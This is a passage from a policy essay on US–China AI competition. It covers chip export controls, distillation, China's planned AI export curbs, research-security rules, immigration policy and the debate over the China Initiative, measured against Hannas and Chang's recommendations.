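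The claim is hard to test because the committee doesn't define "competitive" or estimate how far behind China would be without each of the four inputs. It also acknowledges that China has some of the world's best AI engineers and that hardware constraints "have not stopped China's progress at the model layer".

On April 16, 2026, the day it published its report, the committee heard a different assessment from Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution. Chan called the distillation campaigns serious but said they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He pointed to innovations that Chinese laboratories had published and American researchers recognized. DeepSeek, for instance, had reduced the computation needed for attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate parts of a text to one another, and Z.AI had adopted its method.

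Published methods are good evidence that Chinese laboratories can do original work, because other researchers can examine and test them. The methods don't show that these laboratories could have built their best models without foreign chips, and Chan makes no such claim.

For hardware, Chan cited market share. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more of the market before 2023. This large shift is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because American controls took many of Nvidia's best products off the market and Chinese suppliers could gain share without catching up in quality. According to the Select Committee, Chinese companies also tend to train their most advanced models on American chips abroad and use domestic chips largely for running models, which is less demanding.

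Chinese-branded chips can also contain foreign parts. Huawei accounted for about half of the domestic sales in Chan's figure, and the committee cites research that found stockpiled foreign components in every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made nearly three million of the main computing components for one Huawei processor, believing they were for another Chinese company, which passed them on. Some of the 41 percent may therefore be foreign technology sold under a Chinese brand, and the stockpiled parts will eventually run out.

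Chan and the committee disagree less about the present than their conclusions suggest. Chan accepts that export controls have slowed Chinese AI by making large-scale computing harder to get. He thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones through some combination of efficiency, smuggling, rented computing and distillation, most of which depend on foreign technology. He and the committee disagree mainly about how long this dependence will last. Chan expects the controls to slow China in the near term but not to halt it, and thinks they have probably spurred it to build its own supply chain. He cited Huawei's expected production of 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. The committee cited an estimate by US officials of no more than about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025.

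Chan is more convincing on whether China could keep making progress, but the committee is more convincing on how fast China's leading companies will advance in the next few years, especially now that Moonshot expects such a large delay.

### What flows out of China

American companies use Chinese AI too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and inexpensive. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models, and concludes that the borrowing "goes both ways".

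Airbnb uses the Chinese model Qwen because it is good and cheap, but few people would say that Airbnb depends on China, since it could presumably pay more for another model. Chinese companies that use American technology don't necessarily depend on it either. The case for dependence is stronger for advanced chips, because these companies have no equally good alternative supplier.

China may soon restrict this outward flow. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they plan to restrict or ban, including 23 in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a threshold both Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed.

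Two weeks earlier, Ryan Fedasiuk had predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If the ministries adopt the draft, American companies could lose access to the strongest new Chinese models. They could still run the models they have already downloaded, because export rules cannot take those copies back.

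## What did the authors want the United States to do, and what has been done?

In 2019, Hannas and Chang advised the US government to manage technology transfers to China, but did not ask for export bans. They gave this advice because they had "low confidence" that persuasion or penalties would make China give up its transfer practices, and they thought China's leaders would find the alternative, a more liberal society, too risky.

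### The advice of 2019

Hannas and Chang wanted better information before anything else. They proposed a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, to track technology deals on a much larger scale than CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Its staff would come from the intelligence agencies, law enforcement and several government departments, and would include people who read Chinese and understood the technology. They expected the data to help officials block harmful deals and find projects worth doing with China.

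Hannas and Chang proposed that a group of experts from government, industry and universities decide which transfers were harmful. The experts would weigh a transfer's immediate effect on American security and the economy against its longer-term effects on trade and global development, and consider what the world loses when countries fail to collaborate. Hannas and Chang declined to propose lists of banned technologies, though they accepted that standards might lead to lists later. They admitted that good criteria would be hard to write and left that task to the experts.

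They also proposed that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center run an outreach campaign to warn companies, universities and foreign students about the risks and penalties of some unsupervised transfers. The campaign would explain American expectations to Chinese officials too, although the authors doubted that persuasion would work.

The last two recommendations aimed to strengthen the United States regardless of what China did. Foreign AI specialists would get a clear path from a temporary visa to citizenship, with their own visa categories and no country-based caps on green cards. The government would also add AI to school curricula and offer scholarships and cheap loans to future scientists. Hannas and Chang set no budget or order of priority for the five proposals, so a government could easily adopt the warnings without the visa changes.

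### Harder proposals in 2023

Hannas and Chang attached 18 proposals to Hannas's September 2023 testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. One would prohibit anyone receiving a federal research grant, whatever their nationality, from joining a talent program or technology support group linked to a "designated threat" country. Another would widen the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires certain people working for foreign interests to disclose it, to cover talent-program participants and organizations that arrange technology transfers, including associations whose charters identify them with such a country. This might cover many Sino-American professional associations, since the 2019 survey found that they usually pledged on their Chinese-language websites to support China's development.

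Instead of the task force, Hannas now proposed a National Science and Technology Analysis Center, preferably outside the intelligence community. He argued that the intelligence agencies have budgets for collecting secrets and treat openly available science as an afterthought. He said China had more than 100,000 professionals collecting and analyzing open scientific information. He told Congress that he had "nothing useful to say" about how to counter China's AI, only that the government was not equipped to understand it.

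In their 2023 list, Hannas and Chang added restrictions but kept the proposal to help foreign students become permanent residents and citizens.

### Research rules and the missing center

As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have created the center. In 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments formed a Disruptive Technology Strike Force, but it pursues violations of export law and does not survey foreign science. The National Science Foundation backs the SECURE initiative, which helps universities judge research-security risks and is closer to the outreach that Hannas and Chang wanted. In his *Statement for the Record* (2026), David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, asked for a White House council to unify export controls, investment screening and research protections, which suggests that much of the coordination was still missing.

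The government did much more about research grants. A January 2021 presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, required agencies to make funded researchers disclose foreign support and participation in talent programs. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 barred participants in "malign" foreign talent programs from federally funded research projects. A program is malign under the act if it has links to a country of concern, such as China, and imposes one of several listed conditions, such as hiding the arrangement or transferring intellectual property without permission. Researchers may still give talks at international conferences.

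In 2023, Hannas and Chang asked for a broader version of a ban that Congress had already passed. The disclosure rules are well suited to the problem they described in 2019, because researchers must now report arrangements that nobody used to check. But the rules apply only to people with federal funding, so a company engineer without a grant doesn't have to report anything.

Nebraska and Texas have taken measures that include the registration of agents of adversary nations, according to Michael Lucci, who runs the advocacy group State Armor. He testified at a June 2026 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026).

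Congress has invested less in science than it authorized. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $81 billion for the National Science Foundation over five years, but Congress must approve the money each year. In 2024 the foundation received about $9 billion of the $15.6 billion authorized. A year later the Trump administration proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, and Congress rejected most of the cut.

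### The 2026 bills

To control technology itself, the government has relied on the kind of list that Hannas and Chang declined to propose. Export controls specify which chips need a license, and Congress may soon tighten them through the annual defense bill.

Three measures before Congress had not become law as of December 5. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It entered the Senate's version of the defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them, and the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures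 for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders could release the text within days.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" audits as one way to check where chips are. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips out before they arrive. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to start requiring the checks.

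Congress has moved more slowly on distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess attempts to extract the capabilities of American models, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April. The next day the White House accused China of stealing AI models and promised to work with American companies to stop it.

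The bill was still pending in July, when the Center for Data Innovation (2026) urged Congress to narrow it before passing it. The Center objected that the bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on violations of terms of service. AI companies write those terms, so they would partly decide what the government may punish. The same month, members of both parties introduced another bill to let AI companies share information about such attacks (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

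### Immigration

Policy has departed from the 2019 report most on immigration. The House version of what became the CHIPS and Science Act would have exempted foreigners with doctorates in science and technology from the green-card caps. Negotiators dropped the exemption, so the final law restricted talent programs but did nothing to keep foreign scientists in the country.

In an October 2023 order on AI, President Biden told agencies to make it easier for AI specialists to get visas. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The H-1B is the main work visa for skilled foreigners, and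 people born in China received 12 percent of approvals in 2023.

Hannas and Chang wanted a reliable immigration route for foreign founders of AI companies. Since March 2026, the Small Business Administration has instead limited its main loan programs to businesses owned entirely by US citizens or nationals, which excludes founders with green cards, who previously qualified, according to Yang (2026), in *Testimony of John C. Yang*.

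Official statements about Chinese students conflicted. In August 2025 Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 of them, more than twice the number then enrolled. An AI researcher deciding where to spend the next ten years would have had trouble knowing which statement to believe.

In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) argues that such restrictions risk hurting the United States more than China. Chinese students staff American laboratories, and most of those who earn science doctorates stay for years. Simon recommends "smart openness", with education and basic research open by default, stricter controls in defined sensitive areas, and federal money to help universities comply. He also wants regularly updated lists of those areas. Hannas and Chang avoided such lists, but Simon makes a good argument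 that they are needed because universities tend to forbid too much when they are unsure of the rules.

Simon argues persuasively that the United States has gained a great deal from Chinese students. He is less persuasive on how these gains compare with the harm from illicit transfers, because he gives many figures for the benefits of openness and hardly any for the harm.

### The China Initiative and the case for caution

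Critics of research security also worry that suspicion of ordinary academic ties harms innocent scientists and sends talented people to China. Their main evidence is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to fight economic espionage. In 2020 a senior official told US attorneys in all 94 districts to bring cases, although, as Yang says, there was no apparent reason to think every district had any.

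MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants, 88 percent of whom had Chinese ancestry. Only 19 cases included charges of economic espionage or intellectual property theft. Many of the others concerned researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese ties. Simon reports that by 2021 about a third of the cases had led to convictions, and that many of the disclosure cases had ended in dismissal or acquittal. When the department dropped the name, it acknowledged a "harmful perception" of bias.

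The cases of two professors show why the argument has been hard to settle. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with hiding links to China, but they dropped the case a year later. In December 2021, a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan, which is evidence that some scientists do hide such arrangements. The prosecution did not keep Lieber's expertise out of China, however, because he took a post at a Tsinghua University campus in Shenzhen in 2025.

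The ancestry figure alone doesn't prove bias, since a program aimed at Chinese espionage would probably charge many people with Chinese connections. Case outcomes are better evidence. Yang cites research on the Economic Espionage Act which found that defendants of Asian descent were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have all charges dropped, or plead guilty only to false statements and receive probation. The rates would probably be closer if prosecutors had applied the same standard to everyone.

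In a survey by the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organization, and the University of Arizona, 42 percent of US scientists of Chinese descent felt that the government had racially profiled them. About 38 percent reported difficulty getting research funding and other professional setbacks. Simon also cites research that found departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 percent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic began and jobs in China improved in the same years, so the Initiative probably explains only part of the increase. Most Chinese scientists stayed in the United States, as the records of leading AI researchers also show.

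A 2025 House spending report included language to revive the Initiative, but lawmakers removed that language, according to Chinese for Affirmative Action's *Coalition of Over 80 Asian American Advocacy Organizations Secure Removal*. At the June 2026 hearing, Shedd proposed reviving the Initiative, along with "nuclear-level safeguards" for the trained parameters of AI models and a ban on partnerships with institutions linked to the Chinese military.

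Shedd argued that industrial espionage was a key reason for China's economic and military rise. At the hearing he put the theft at about $600 billion a year. That is the top of the $225 billion to $600 billion range that the private Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property published in 2017, and the range included counterfeit goods and pirated software. His argument about legal transactions is stronger. He wrote that the FBI knows how to catch a foreign officer recruiting a spy, but not what to do when a partly Chinese-owned firm lawfully buys a start-up with valuable technology. Hannas and Chang had described much the same gap in 2019.

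John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, accepted that Chinese espionage was a real threat but asked the committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). He wanted investigators to act on evidence of what people had done, not on their ancestry, and to stop treating paperwork errors as crimes. The committee's senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, supported him, and its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said he "totally" agreed that policy must distinguish the Chinese government from Chinese Americans.

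A recent conviction partly supports both sides. Legis1 reports that in January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, in a case about AI technology from an American company. Hannas and Chang lacked this kind of documented AI case in 2019. But prosecutors first charged Ding in 2024, two years after the China Initiative ended, so they evidently did not need the initiative to bring such a case.

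Hannas and Chang agree partly with Shedd and partly with Yang. Their 2023 proposals would restrict more researchers than current law does, and Shedd would welcome their call to give prosecutors enough resources to pursue intellectual-property theft. But in 2019 they wanted officials to review the screening of foreign scientists and concentrate it on "the venues, actors and practices of greatest concern", which is close to what Yang asked for seven years later.
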